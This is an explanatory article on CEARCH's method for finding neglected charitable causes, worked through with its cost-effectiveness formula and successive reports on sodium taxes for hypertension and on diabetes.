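# CEARCH's research method: how Joel Tan's organisation searches for neglected causes

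## What is CEARCH, and why does it search for new causes?

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, or CEARCH (pronounced "search"), is a small organisation that looks for the problems on which charitable money would do the most good. Joel Tan, a former civil servant who then became a consultant on political, economic and policy research, founded it in 2022 through Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which trains people for two months to start charities and then helps to fund those charities. CEARCH began with a USD 100,000 grant and one staff member. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as they can.

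Tan (2022) launched the organisation with the post *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*, which set the aim of discovering a "Cause X" every three years and greatly increasing support for it. Cause X is effective altruists' name for a problem that belongs among their top priorities but that nobody has yet put there. Tan had in mind a cause orders of magnitude more important than the current priorities. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting*, which introduced that year's five new charities, gives shorter-term targets. Within a year, CEARCH aimed to identify 1,000 causes, find one at least ten times as cost-effective as the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell, and get informal agreements from three major effective altruist organisations to use its research. CEARCH researches causes in three rounds of increasing depth, and only those that still score well go on to the next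 round.

CEARCH has since begun making grants as well as advising on them. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research* (2025), describes it as a research and grantmaking organisation, and Tan has written that CEARCH's report on high blood pressure informs its own global health grants.

### Causes, DALYs and the GiveWell yardstick

CEARCH uses "cause" to mean a problem, and how broadly to define each problem is partly a matter of taste. When the commenter Aidan Alexander asked why asteroids and fungal disease were not both just parts of global health, Tan answered that the division is "fairly arbitrary" and described a hierarchy. The broadest groups include problems that affect people now, problems that affect people in the far future, and problems that affect animals. Each group divides into narrower and narrower causes, such as from global health to communicable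 disease to mosquito-borne disease to malaria. Narrow causes are easier to research, but there are more of them, and a researcher who looks only at narrow ones can miss a solution that serves several at once. For example, a vaccine against fungal infections in general would never come up in a study of candidiasis alone.

Alexander also asked whether CEARCH was really studying causes or solutions. Tan answered that nobody can study causes without studying solutions, because a huge problem is a bad place to put money if no donor can do anything about it. So CEARCH scores each cause by the best intervention it has found. In the first round, when there is no time to examine every option, it uses whichever one looks best in a brief survey.

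Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), illustrates these criteria with lead poisoning. Lead poisoning is important because it causes over 1.5 million deaths a year. It was neglected, with philanthropists spending only about USD 10–15 million a year on it, while malaria and tuberculosis, with similar burdens, attracted a hundred times more. Neglect matters because the first dollars into a field tend to do the most good. Lead poisoning is also tractable, meaning that extra money can produce progress. After a study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving treats the three criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. CEARCH uses the same three factors in a formula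 to calculate cost-effectiveness directly, from the first week of work on a cause.

CEARCH measures its results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit the World Health Organization also uses. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines the DALYs of a disease as the years of life that people lose by dying early plus the years of healthy life that they lose by living with the condition. Someone who dies 40 years early loses 40 DALYs, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health loses two. Our World in Data's *Burden of disease* explains that adding the two kinds of loss together makes it possible to compare things that kill but disable few people, such as drowning or measles, with things that disable without killing, such as cataracts. CEARCH scores an intervention by how many DALYs it averts.

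A score in DALYs per USD 100,000 means little without a comparison, and CEARCH uses GiveWell for this. GiveWell has researched global health and development since 2007, and its donors have given over USD 3.5 billion to the organisations it recommends. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes: medicine to prevent malaria, nets against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, vitamin A supplements, and cash for caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring babies for vaccination. GiveWell estimates that these programmes cost USD 3,500 to 5,500 per life saved, so USD 100,000 saves about 18 to 29 lives. It rates the evidence for each programme as very strong or exceptionally strong.

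These four are a sensible benchmark because a donor can always give to them, so a new cause has to beat them to justify a change of plan. GiveWell describes them as the most reliable programmes it knows, but says that others it supports may do much more per dollar, with much less certainty. Only 29% of the USD 427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025 went to the four. When CEARCH estimates in a first-round report that a cause is twice as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity, it is comparing a week of desk research with an estimate based on many studies and years of monitoring.

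### The case for a systematic search

Tan lists effective altruism's main causes as global health, animal welfare and risk from AI, and says nobody chose them by going through the alternatives. The philosopher Peter Singer, an early influence, happened to strongly support animal rights. The Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, happened to be in Oxford, where much of the early movement was.

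An accident can still lead to the right answer, so the history shows only that the question is open. To justify a new organisation, Tan also has to show that a search would probably find something better. He points out that there are a vast number of possible causes, and that researchers have not always had time to list a thousand or more and evaluate them all. He added a rough argument in the comments. The global health interventions catalogued by the Disease Control Priorities project differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 10,000. If interventions across health, violent conflict, political reform and economic policy differ at least as much, then perhaps some cause is 1,000 to 10,000 times better than GiveWell's top charities, though he ended with "it's so hard to say". The inference is loose, because a wide gap between the worst and the best doesn't determine how much better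 the best is than GiveWell's charities, which careful people picked and which may already be near the top.

The case does not depend on a gap that large, because research costs little compared with the money it might redirect. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, a later profile, reports CEARCH's own estimate that its work may be 60 times as cost-effective as GiveWell, and Charity Entrepreneurship's estimate that it could be 8 times as cost-effective as the movement's existing top causes. The profile cautions against taking either figure literally.

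A commenter called calebp objected under Tan's post that the movement had been searching for new causes all along. Holden Karnofsky, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, all prominent members, had moved from global health and development towards longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. GiveWell had set up GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours had spun out a separate evaluator of animal charities. Many ordinary members had also compared causes themselves, and their conclusions are some evidence too. On this view, people haven't found better causes because the present ones are very good, at least according to some worldview.

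Coefficient Giving's record supports this objection better than calebp's own examples do. Since 2012 it has investigated hundreds of possible causes, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms, starting with shallow investigations and going deeper on the promising ones. So one organisation was already applying one framework to a long list of causes, much as Tan proposed to do. His claim that systematic research was lacking therefore looks too strong, though the milder version, that earlier work was "not always fully systematic", still holds.

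MichaelStJules, another commenter, offered a different explanation for the same three causes: each wins under a particular standard of evidence.

- Donors who want randomised trials of benefits to humans will end up with GiveWell's charities, partly because money goes further in poor countries, where governments and households have not yet paid for the cheapest improvements.
- Those who accept weaker studies, but still want feedback on whether they are succeeding, will prefer policy work and research. If they also give substantial moral weight to animals, campaigns to change how companies and institutions treat farmed animals will come out ahead of GiveWell too.
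- Anyone willing to stake nearly everything on a small change in the probability of extinction, with almost no feedback, will favour work on global catastrophes. AI stands out there, as the risk that many in the movement think both the most likely and the most neglected.

If this is right, the three causes are not an accident, or at least the accident did no harm. A new Cause X would then have to beat, by at least one of these standards, causes that people have already searched for quite hard.

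Tan replied mostly to calebp. He agreed that a lot of research was going on but said he was concerned about comparability. A cause can look better or worse depending on the method, so a thousand causes judged by a thousand people yield less usable information than a thousand causes judged by one organisation in one way. This seems correct as an answer to calebp's point about members doing their own research, but it is a much weaker answer to MichaelStJules. A single method requires decisions about how much evidence is enough and how much animals and future people count, and those decisions affect every score. The scores can be compared with one another, but a reader who would have decided differently cannot simply adopt the ranking.

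Comparability also depends on getting through the list. Another commenter, David Mears, calculated that at a week per cause, 1,000 causes a year would take 20 researchers. Tan had first hoped to spend a day or less on each, but found this too short for reading, modelling, checking and writing up. He named feasibility as his main remaining doubt, and wondered whether it might be more practical to estimate how optimistic each evaluator tends to be, correct their scores and compare those. His doubt was well founded, since Charity Entrepreneurship later reported that CEARCH, by then a team of two, drew up a list of 400 causes over 2022–23 and researched 17 of them.

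calebp asked why the target was three years and not one or six. Tan replied that the number was "fairly arbitrary", a stretch goal to push the organisation, and that he had no good sense of how long a discovery would take.

### The first three results

An organisation that can study only a small part of its list has to choose which causes to study, and the obvious way is to go by hunches about which look promising. Tan's launch post includes a small test of such hunches. He gave a first-round study to each of three causes he had picked out of interest, and reported how he had expected them to rank. He expected fungal disease to come first, because the harm is certain and decent solutions seemed to exist. He put nuclear war second, because change looked extremely hard to bring about and the yearly risk is fairly low. He put asteroids last, because a strike is extremely unlikely, preventing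 one is expensive, and NASA was already working on the problem. Its DART spacecraft had just shown that a collision can shift an asteroid's orbit.

| Cause | Intervention scored | Expected place | Actual place | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Lobbying for asteroid defence | 3 | 1 | 1,352 | 2.1x |
| Fungal disease | Vaccine development | 1 | 2 | 1,104 | 1.7x |
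| Nuclear war | Lobbying for abolition | 2 | 3 | 248 | 0.39x |

None of the three came near ten times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness. Tan called the ranking moderately surprising. He warned against reading much into such a small sample, but still counted the result as a point against choosing causes by intuition.

Tan's wrong guess about the ranking matters very little. Three causes can finish in six different orders, so even someone with fairly good instincts will often miss the right one. Tan also correctly guessed that fungal disease would rank above nuclear abolition. Asteroid defence beat fungal disease by about 22%, much less than the error one should expect from a week's work. The one real surprise is that asteroid defence scored more than five times as high as nuclear abolition.

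Even that result depends on how one counts costs. The asteroid plan is to lobby the US government to keep a rocket ready for a late interception. Tan counts the rocket as about USD 593,000 of a total cost of USD 22.3 million, because he allows for the chance that the lobbying fails and values US government money far below a donor's. There is a fair reason for discounting government money, since Congress would not otherwise have spent it on malaria nets. But if the total cost rose above roughly USD 120 million, as it would with a large rocket at close to full price, asteroids would drop below nuclear abolition and the ranking would match the one Tan had expected. The test compared Tan's intuition with his model, and we cannot tell from three cases which was wrong.

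A commenter called Ardenlk asked whether the nuclear figure included the chance that a nuclear war leads to collapse and then extinction. It did not, and Tan thought that including it would make little difference to the headline result, though he allowed that this might depend on one's view of "astronomical waste", the loss of all the people who would otherwise have lived. On the third of MichaelStJules's positions, that loss is most of what is at stake. The last-place ranking also applied only to abolishing nuclear weapons, not to nuclear war as a cause. In February 2023 CEARCH scored a second approach, limiting the size of arsenals, at over three million DALYs per USD 100,000, more than ten thousand times the figure for abolition.

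## How does CEARCH turn a cause into a number?

CEARCH scores every cause with one formula. The result is the marginal expected value (MEV), the number of DALYs that an extra USD 100,000 should avert on average. CEARCH published the formula at its launch:

**MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)**

- *t* is tractability, the share of the problem that the extra money would solve.
- *p* is the probability that a benefit or cost arises at all. It is 100% for a disease that people already have, and much lower for a nuclear war.
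- *m* is moral weight, the value of the benefit to one person, in DALYs.
- *s* is scale, the number of people who benefit at any one time.
- *c* is persistence, which works roughly as a number of years.

The Σ means that CEARCH works out p × m × s × c for each benefit and each drawback of solving the problem, and adds up the results. For abolishing nuclear weapons, for instance, it counts both the deaths this would prevent in nuclear war and the deaths it might cause in conventional wars because deterrence would be weaker.

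The sum is the value of solving the whole problem, or its importance, and t is the fraction of the problem that the money would solve. Neglectedness has no separate letter because it affects both c and t. If governments or other charities would solve a problem in ten years anyway, solving it now gains only ten years of benefit, so c is small. And since the first dollars into a field tend to do the most good, t is also small where many donors are already active. Persistence (c) also accounts for problems that shrink without anyone targeting them, as when economic growth improves sanitation and nutrition.

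### What it would be worth to end high blood pressure

Tan's *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (2022), which took about a week's work, applied the formula to high blood pressure. Doctors define hypertension as systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, above 140 mm Hg. Harm begins at around 110 to 115, so Tan included the harm from all pressure above that level and estimated that high blood pressure would cause 243 million DALYs worldwide in 2023.

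Persistence took more work, because Tan had to forecast the disease's burden without the campaign. He fitted the yearly burden from 1990 to 2019 to three variables (DALYs lost per person after adjusting for age, population size, and median age) and extended the trends. The forecast burden grows for some time, then falls to zero after 2089. That date is hard to believe, and it results from extending straight-line trends so far ahead. CEARCH replaced the model in its next round.

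Tan then discounted each future year for three ways in which the benefit might end early:

- **Policy reversal, 0.4% a year.** He was going to score a tax on sodium, the harmful part of salt. No country had repealed one, but very few had tried one, so he used the rate at which countries had repealed taxes on sugary drinks.
- **Existential risk, 0.07% a year.** Preventing a heart attack in 2060 does no good if everyone died in 2050. Tan took forecasts of nuclear war, giving most weight to forecasters with good track records, and divided by ten because a nuclear war might not kill everyone.
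- **General uncertainty, 0.1% a year,** for anything he had not thought of.

These discounts affect the result much less than the forecast of the disease does. Together they remove under 0.6% a year, so a benefit in 2089 still counts for more than two thirds of its full value.

The health total comes to 1.08 × 10¹⁰ DALYs, about 44 times the burden of 2023, so c is effectively 44 years. Tan then added lost income, since people with hypertension pay for treatment, miss work and die early. He used three studies of these costs (one of 15 countries, one of the United States and one of China) to estimate that ending hypertension would be worth as much each year as doubling 213 million people's incomes for that year. CEARCH counts each doubling as 0.21 DALYs.

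| Benefit | p | m × s, first year | c | Total DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 100% | 243 million | about 44 | 1.08 × 10¹⁰ |
| Income | 100% | 213 million × 0.21 = 45 million | about 44 | 0.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Sum | | | | 1.28 × 10¹⁰ |

Tan counted no downsides in this calculation. He left out the lost pleasure of salty food, reasoning that people's tastes adjust, and the loss of free choice, which he expected to be tiny.

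### How many healthy years is a doubled income worth?

CEARCH values doubling one person's income for a year at 0.21 healthy years, so one healthy year is worth nearly five doublings. GiveWell values a year of healthy life lost to disability at 2.3 doublings, less than half as much. Using GiveWell's rate would raise CEARCH's total for high blood pressure by only about 17%, because 84% of the benefit is health, but it could double the score of a cause whose main benefit is income.

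Governments often take their exchange rate from the "value of a statistical life". Economists estimate how much money people want for accepting a small extra risk of death, then divide the money by the risk. If workers want USD 500 more a year for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a life is USD 5 million. The figures come from surveys, wages in dangerous jobs, or what people pay for safety features such as airbags. According to GiveWell, such estimates often imply that a healthy year is worth roughly two to three doublings of income, though there is little relevant research.

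Tan thinks this method undervalues life. People don't do the division when they choose a job. They may not know the risk, and they name similar sums for risks that differ tenfold or more. A worker who is afraid of unemployment will accept a dangerous job for too little. Firefighters accept danger partly to help others, and other workers accept it because they trust their managers. People who take dangerous jobs also tend to mind danger less than most, so their wages are a poor guide to what the average person would want.

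Tan prefers a survey that the research organisation IDinsight ran for GiveWell in Kenya and Ghana. Interviewers asked people to choose, as if for their whole community, between saving lives and doubling incomes. Since people may exaggerate how much they value life so as not to sound cold, CEARCH adjusts the answers downward, using earlier studies of this bias. Tan concedes that the right size for this correction is uncertain. He also points out that the survey stopped at 10,000 doublings per life, so it could not measure how much more than that anyone valued a life.

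IDinsight's chief economist, who had worked on the survey, doubted this reasoning. The wish to look good probably affects both methods, and without the strong assumption that both undervalue life, there is no reason to think the higher figure is closer to the truth. Tan replied that paying to avert a small risk feels like a practical decision rather than a moral one. Declining to pay for a lifebuoy beside a pond doesn't feel like refusing to save a drowning child, even when the two are statistically equivalent. Respondents' comments, such as that life is priceless, also made him think that many would have gone far beyond the survey's limit.

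The economist's objection seems right. Some of the errors on Tan's list can push the value of a statistical life up. If people ask for the same sum whatever the risk, dividing that sum by a very small risk gives a very high value. The community survey is also biased upward, by an amount CEARCH can only estimate. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* gives a better reason for preferring the survey: the value of a statistical life covers only reductions in the risk of death, while moral weights concern how much a society should value different kinds of benefit. A charity choosing between health and income needs moral weights.

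### The chance of winning a sodium tax

For the other half of the formula, Tan had to choose an intervention. He thought outsiders could do little about exercise or stress, and that medicines would cost more than a change of policy. He therefore chose lobbying for a tax of USD 0.23 per gram on sodium above the recommended maximum, with fresh fruit, vegetables, meat and dairy exempt. He later called this quick choice "definitely the weakest part" of the first-round process. One commenter objected that a month's supply of a common blood pressure drug costs USD 3.75 in the United States and lowers pressure three to four times as much as eating less salt. Tan answered that donors would have to keep paying for drugs year after year.

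To estimate the chance that a government would agree, Tan combined an outside view, which uses the record of similar cases, with an inside view, which uses the particulars of this one. The outside view rests on three sets of cases:

- A Thai medical society had campaigned for a sodium tax since at least 2015. The government seemed about to introduce one in 2022 but postponed it because the economy was weak, and Tan gave it a 50% chance of happening in 2023. He presumably spread this over the years of the campaign, since a third of 50% is already more than his final average.
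- Some of the countries that have a national strategy to reduce salt have also adopted a sodium tax, and Tan used their share as a success rate.
- Charity Entrepreneurship had collected data on how often lobbying for tobacco taxes succeeds.

Tan weighted the three estimates equally, saying that their flaws balance out, and got a 12% chance of success. But each flaw he mentions makes success look too likely, so averaging the estimates doesn't correct them. Conditions in Thailand were unusually favourable. A government with a salt strategy already has people inside it who want less salt, whereas a charity has to find such allies first. And tobacco is easier to tax than salt, because not everyone smokes.

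The inside view rests on less evidence. A salt tax had 42.2% support in an Irish poll, and Tonga had taxed unhealthy foods, so Tan thought the chance was above 10%. But 42.2% is a minority, and critics worry about the effect of such taxes on the poor. He settled on 17%. He trusts this kind of reasoning less, so he gave the outside view most of the weight, and the inside view had little effect on the combined figure of 13%. CEARCH's later rounds put the chance at 3% and then 9%, for a broader set of policies.

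### From less salt to less disease

If a government does adopt the tax, people should eat about 67 mg less sodium a day. That figure comes almost entirely from a modelling study of Australia by Cobiac and colleagues (2017). The results of a New Zealand experiment by Waterlander and colleagues (2019) work out at a reduction of nearly 400 mg per person per day, but Tan gave it a thousandth of the weight because it measured purchases in a laboratory setting and tested a different tax. This was a cautious choice, since equal weights would have more than tripled the effect.

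To estimate the effect on health, Tan used a trial that He et al. reported in 2000. People who cut their sodium by about 823 mg a day were 38% less likely to develop hypertension (6.06% did, against 9.76% of the others). Tan assumed that every milligram contributes equally, so a cut of 67 mg would reduce hypertension in the country by 3.1%. A country of average size has 1/193 of the world's population, so a successful campaign would remove about 0.016% of the global burden. Multiplying by the 13% chance of success gives roughly 0.002%.

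A commenter questioned whether every milligram of sodium contributes equally. The body regulates its own blood pressure, so a very small cut in sodium may lower it less than proportionally. In pooled trials, eating 4.4 g less salt a day lowered systolic pressure by about 4 mm Hg. The tax would cut sodium by only about a twenty-fifth as much, so a proportional effect would be less than 0.2 mm Hg, far too little to detect in one patient. The commenter acknowledged that a tiny effect on millions of people can still add up to a lot, but the score then depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. Tan agreed that this was a major open issue.

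### The price of a campaign

Tan estimated the cost of lobbying one government at USD 123,000. This is the average of one year's income of World Action on Salt, Sugar and Health, an established campaign group, and one year's spending by a two-person charity, at USD 50,000 per person. Commenters thought a single year was optimistic. Tan replied, drawing partly on his time in government, that a charity in a low- or middle-income country can reach cabinet ministers within a year if there is interest, and that if there isn't, civil servants will make that clear well before then. A second year would cut the score by almost half.

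The government also has to spend money to set up the tax. Cobiac and colleagues' estimate for Australia is USD 0.93 per person, or nearly USD 40 million in a country of average size. The government pays only if the campaign succeeds, so the expected cost is about USD 5 million. Tan entered this as USD 14,000 because, as with the asteroid rocket, he valued government money far below a donor's, here at roughly a 350th. The donor's dollar could have gone to GiveWell's charities, which do far more good than handing out cash in poor countries, whereas the average government's dollar would have benefited richer people, to whom extra money makes less difference.

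With the cost at USD 137,000, the remaining arithmetic is short. Spending that sum solves about 0.00002 of the problem, so USD 100,000 solves 0.0000149 of it:

**1.28 × 10¹⁰ × 0.0000149 ≈ 190,000 DALYs per USD 100,000**

CEARCH's unrounded figure is 190,927, about 300 times its estimate for a GiveWell top charity. This is an average across successful campaigns, which would each avert about two million DALYs, and the 87% of campaigns that would avert none.

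Most of the 300 comes from the discount on government money. If Tan had counted the USD 5 million in full, the score would have been about 5,100 DALYs, or eight times GiveWell's, a little short of the tenfold advantage CEARCH was looking for. Tan said that the result depends mainly on the discount, and that without it the tax would still be roughly ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Some discount is fair, but his is for an average government, and it ought to be smaller in a poor country, where the same money might have paid for clinics.

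### What would have happened anyway

Discounting government money helps CEARCH estimate counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Forecasting the disease also helps, since CEARCH should not take credit for a decline that was coming anyway. A commenter named Bruce pointed out that neither adjustment accounts for governments that would eventually have adopted a sodium tax without the charity's help. In those countries, the campaign only brings the tax forward. If it does so by five years, the benefit is about 1.2 × 10⁹ DALYs, roughly a tenth of Tan's total.

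Tan first answered that the forecast might already account for policies that governments would adopt without the campaign, since past salt policies have helped to shape the trend in disease. That argument works for the world as a whole but not for the country where the campaign succeeds. If that country would have passed the tax in 2028 anyway, the campaign has no effect there after 2028, whatever the global trend. In its next round, CEARCH accepted the objection and added two discounts, one for the salt policies that governments already have and one for those they would later adopt anyway.

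The second discount turned out to be small. Governments had been adopting the most effective salt policies at a rate of only 0.8% a year, and in the latest report Tan puts the chance for any one country at 1% a year. At that rate a typical country would wait decades, so a successful campaign brings its policy forward by much more than Bruce's five years. But campaigns probably succeed most often where politicians are already sympathetic, as in Thailand, and those countries would have acted soonest anyway. If so, using an average rate for all countries overstates the campaign's effect.

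The same question arises when a charity raises money for other charities. Giving What We Can (GWWC) asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, and some pledgers would have given the money anyway. GWWC estimates that the average pledger donates USD 100,000, but that the pledge generates only about USD 15,000 for high-impact charities after discounts for time, less effective gifts, and gifts people would have made anyway. CEARCH accounts for the last of these with a "counterfactual coefficient", the fraction of donations that happen only because of the organisation. In *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, CEARCH estimates this fraction by combining GWWC's surveys with outside evidence.

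CEARCH puts this fraction at 0.35 for the average pledger, who is usually Western, and expects it to be 0.62 in Asia. Tan (2025) reports in *Effective Giving in Asia* that all the experts he consulted thought Asians less likely than Westerners to give effectively without a local organisation promoting the pledge. In its *Deep Report on Effective Giving in Asia*, CEARCH still values an Asian pledge less overall, at USD 14,000 in donations to GiveWell compared with USD 20,000 for an average pledge, because it expects Asian pledgers to be less likely to give at all and less concerned with effectiveness when they do.

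Without the adjustment, the fraction in Asia would also be 0.35, and an Asian pledge would be worth much less, about USD 7,900. CEARCH estimates that promoting effective giving in Asia averts the equivalent of 8,106 DALYs per USD 100,000, about ten times what GiveWell's charities achieve. It warns that this figure is highly uncertain and that some inputs are subjective judgements. The 0.62 appears to be partly such a judgement, since the five places CEARCH has in mind (Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea) had no public-facing organisation of this kind in August 2025 whose donors it could have surveyed.

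## How does a cause pass from a shallow to a deep report?

CEARCH picked high blood pressure out of hundreds of possible causes. After one week of work, it gave a sodium tax a score of 190,927 DALYs per USD 100,000, and then had to decide whether that score justified more research.

### Gathering the candidates

In June 2023 CEARCH's *Longlist of Causes* had about 400 entries. Tan's team started from an earlier list by the researcher Nuño Sempere and asked organisations and individuals inside and outside effective altruism for more. They also worked backwards from outcomes, using the Global Burden of Disease database and the World Database of Happiness to find what makes people ill or happy, and then looked for the underlying causes.

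Some entries overlap, such as air pollution in general and soot inside homes, partly by design and partly because CEARCH had no time to tidy the list. The list leaves out animal welfare because CEARCH lacks good moral weights for animals. That is a big gap in a search meant to test effective altruism's existing priorities, which include animal welfare.

In July 2023 CEARCH ran a Cause Exploration Contest, with USD 300 for the best new cause and USD 700 for the best new way of searching for causes. Nick Laing of OneDay Health won the prize for a new cause by proposing to persuade people in sub-Saharan Africa to soak beans before cooking them. This saves fuel and may benefit health, incomes and the environment, though CEARCH wondered why people weren't already doing it. Jeroen De Ryck won the other prize for suggesting a search for solutions that help with several problems, even if they may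 not be the best answer to any one of them. Tan's examples include front-of-pack food labels, which can reduce how much salt, sugar and energy people consume. As of November 2025, CEARCH's public results included no score for bean soaking.

Sam Hilton's entry on modern slavery, which got an honourable mention, included what Hilton called a 30-second estimate. A campaign to press Western companies would cost USD 2 million a year for ten years and free three quarters of some 700,000 enslaved people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at 12.5 DALYs each. That works out at USD 3 per DALY, or about 33,000 DALYs per USD 100,000, which is more than CEARCH's current score for high blood pressure. But Hilton's arithmetic leaves out the chance that the campaign fails, and quick estimates often look good because their authors haven't had time to think of what could go wrong.

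### Three rounds and a tenfold rule

CEARCH first writes a shallow report on each cause, based on one week of desk research. An intermediate report takes two more weeks and adds interviews with experts. At its launch, CEARCH planned to spend four weeks on a deep report, which may also involve surveys and mathematical models commissioned from outsiders. The deep reports on high blood pressure and diabetes took three weeks each, bringing the total for each of these two causes to about six weeks.

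A cause moves on to the next round only if its estimated cost-effectiveness is at least ten times that of a GiveWell top charity. In 2022 that threshold was about 6,400 DALYs per USD 100,000. CEARCH set the bar this high because shallower research tends to overestimate cost-effectiveness. A cause that looks unimpressive after a week is therefore unlikely to beat GiveWell's charities, and the time is better spent on the next candidate. Tan later gave another reason, which is that CEARCH discounts its estimates less strictly than GiveWell does.

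One source of overestimation is the optimizer's curse, in which picking the highest estimates also tends to pick those that are too high. Suppose CEARCH studied 100 causes that were all exactly as good as GiveWell's charities (1x), and each estimate was wrong by a random factor, as likely to be too low as too high. The causes at the top of the ranking would be the ones with the largest overestimates, and their estimates would all fall to 1x on closer study, even though no one had been optimistic.

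Causes differ in their true value, so a high score is partly merit and partly luck. The proportions depend on how much the causes vary compared with the errors. For example, suppose the true values and the errors follow bell curves of the same width on a logarithmic scale, both centred on 1x, GiveWell's level. The best guess at a cause's true value is then the square root of its score. A cause that scores 100x is probably worth about 10x, and one that scores 10x is probably worth about 3x.

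Systematic optimism is a different problem. If CEARCH assumes that lobbying takes one year when it usually takes three, every lobbying cause scores too high, whether or not it ranks first. Correcting that mistake lowers all those scores but mostly doesn't change their order.

The tenfold rule can also exclude good causes, because random errors can make them look mediocre. A cause that fails the threshold gets no further research that might correct the error. For instance, CEARCH scored productivity at 5,582 DALYs per USD 100,000, just under 9x, and did not take it further.

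### High blood pressure

High blood pressure passed the threshold easily each time, although its score fell with every version.

| Version | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | Change | Chance of success | Expected cut in sodium per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, November 2022 | 190,927 | | 13% | 67 mg |
| Intermediate, April 2023 | 49,419 | −74% | 3% | 951 mg |
| Deep, October 2023 | about 36,620 | −26% | 6% | 414 mg |
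| Deep, August 2025 | 23,168 | −37% | 9% | 414 mg |

The latest score is about an eighth of the first. Tan warned in 2022 that more research might cut the figure by a factor of ten or even a hundred, so it has fallen slightly less than he feared. The chance of success rose twice while the score was falling, so other factors must also have affected the score.

For the intermediate report, CEARCH assumed that a charity would lobby for five policies at once: the tax, compulsory recipe changes for processed foods, changes to the food on offer in particular locations, a public education campaign, and front-of-packet labels. If their effects add up, as CEARCH assumed in the table, people would eat 951 mg less sodium a day, 14 times the cut Tan had expected from the tax alone. A new forecast of the disease and a much higher estimate of its economic cost also nearly doubled the total at stake, to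 2.51 × 10¹⁰ DALYs.

Two other changes lowered the score. CEARCH cut its estimate of the chance of success to 3%, which Tan described as one success for an organisation that tried 33 countries. It also allowed three years instead of one for a campaign to succeed or clearly fail.

Together these four changes would have roughly doubled the score, but it fell by almost three quarters, so other changes must have cut it about eightfold. CEARCH thinks the biggest single cause of the fall was possibly its more pessimistic costing, which includes the extra two years. It also lists the two new discounts for counterfactual impact, but it does not say how much each change mattered.

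The interviews helped with the choice of intervention. The experts agreed that the disease would grow and that prevention is generally better than treatment. One of them kept stressing that people in Africa walk long distances and wait a long time for pills. This partly answers the commenter who pointed out that blood pressure drugs are cheap, since the price of a drug doesn't include the cost of getting it to patients.

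For the deep report, CEARCH commissioned an epidemiologist to model how salt affects disease. The shallow report had estimated that cutting sodium by 67 mg a day in one average country would remove 0.016% of the global burden. The new model reduced that estimate to about 0.0005%, thirty times less. A commenter had questioned this step in 2022, and Tan had called it "an extremely long and complicated chain of calculations". The shallow report's figure was by far the largest overestimate among the inputs that CEARCH has published.

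CEARCH also more than halved the expected cut in sodium. Yet the score fell by only a quarter between the intermediate and deep reports, largely because two changes raised it. The estimated chance of success doubled, and CEARCH began to score campaigns in the most promising countries instead of an average one. It compared countries on how much disease they have, how much governments and charities already do about it, and how fragile the state is. This choice of countries roughly quadrupled the score. In an average country, the October 2023 score would have been only about 9,200, less than a fifth of the intermediate figure.

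It is reasonable to count this gain, because donors can decide where to fund a campaign. But counting it means the deep score measures something different from the earlier scores, which makes the fall look much smaller than it was. It also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, because the countries that look best out of nearly 200 will partly be those whose data happen to err in their favour.

The other new evidence mattered less to the score. CEARCH surveyed people on how much they would mind losing salty food, and took off about 10% for this. It added 0.7% for a reduction in stomach cancer. Charities already working on salt told CEARCH they were short of money but generally not short of talent. This is encouraging for donors, because extra money achieves little where there is nobody to hire.

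CEARCH has not explained the fall from 36,620 to 23,168. Tan describes the August 2025 update only as an edit for readability. The chance of success rose from 6% to 9%, which alone would have raised the score by half, and the estimated burden for 2024 fell by 7%, from 248 million to 231 million DALYs. Some other change must have cut the score by more than half. If the choice of countries still makes a fourfold difference, a campaign in an average country would now score about 5,800, which is below the tenfold threshold.

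### Type 2 diabetes

CEARCH took type 2 diabetes through the same rounds, again looking at policy campaigns, mainly for taxes on sugary drinks. The score for diabetes also fell overall, but not at every step.

| Version | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, January 2023 | 634,277 | |
| Intermediate, April 2023 | 11,036 | −98% |
| Deep, October 2023 | 78,647 | 7.1 times higher |
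| Deep, later revision | about 72,131 | −8% |
| Deep, August 2025 | 40,422 | −44% |

In the intermediate round, the score fell to less than a fiftieth of its shallow value, the steepest fall in either series. CEARCH gives several of the reasons it gave for high blood pressure: lower odds of success, three years of lobbying, and a discount for governments that would have acted anyway. It also began to allow for the time a campaign takes to change the law and the time the law takes to improve health. The second delay arises because people who already have diabetes have already suffered some of the damage.

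CEARCH then predicted that the score would "almost certainly fall" with deeper research, citing its own experience and the optimizer's curse, but the score rose sevenfold. When a commenter asked why, Tan gave two main reasons. CEARCH was now scoring the best countries, where it estimated that a campaign does about seven times as much good as in an average one. It had also based its costs on small local charities instead of large global ones, because local charities pay much lower salaries and tend to already have contacts in government.

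The choice of countries accounts for the whole rise. Dividing 78,647 by seven gives about 11,200, almost exactly the intermediate score. The effects of the cheaper charities and all the other changes must have roughly cancelled out, so deeper research barely changed the estimate for an average country.

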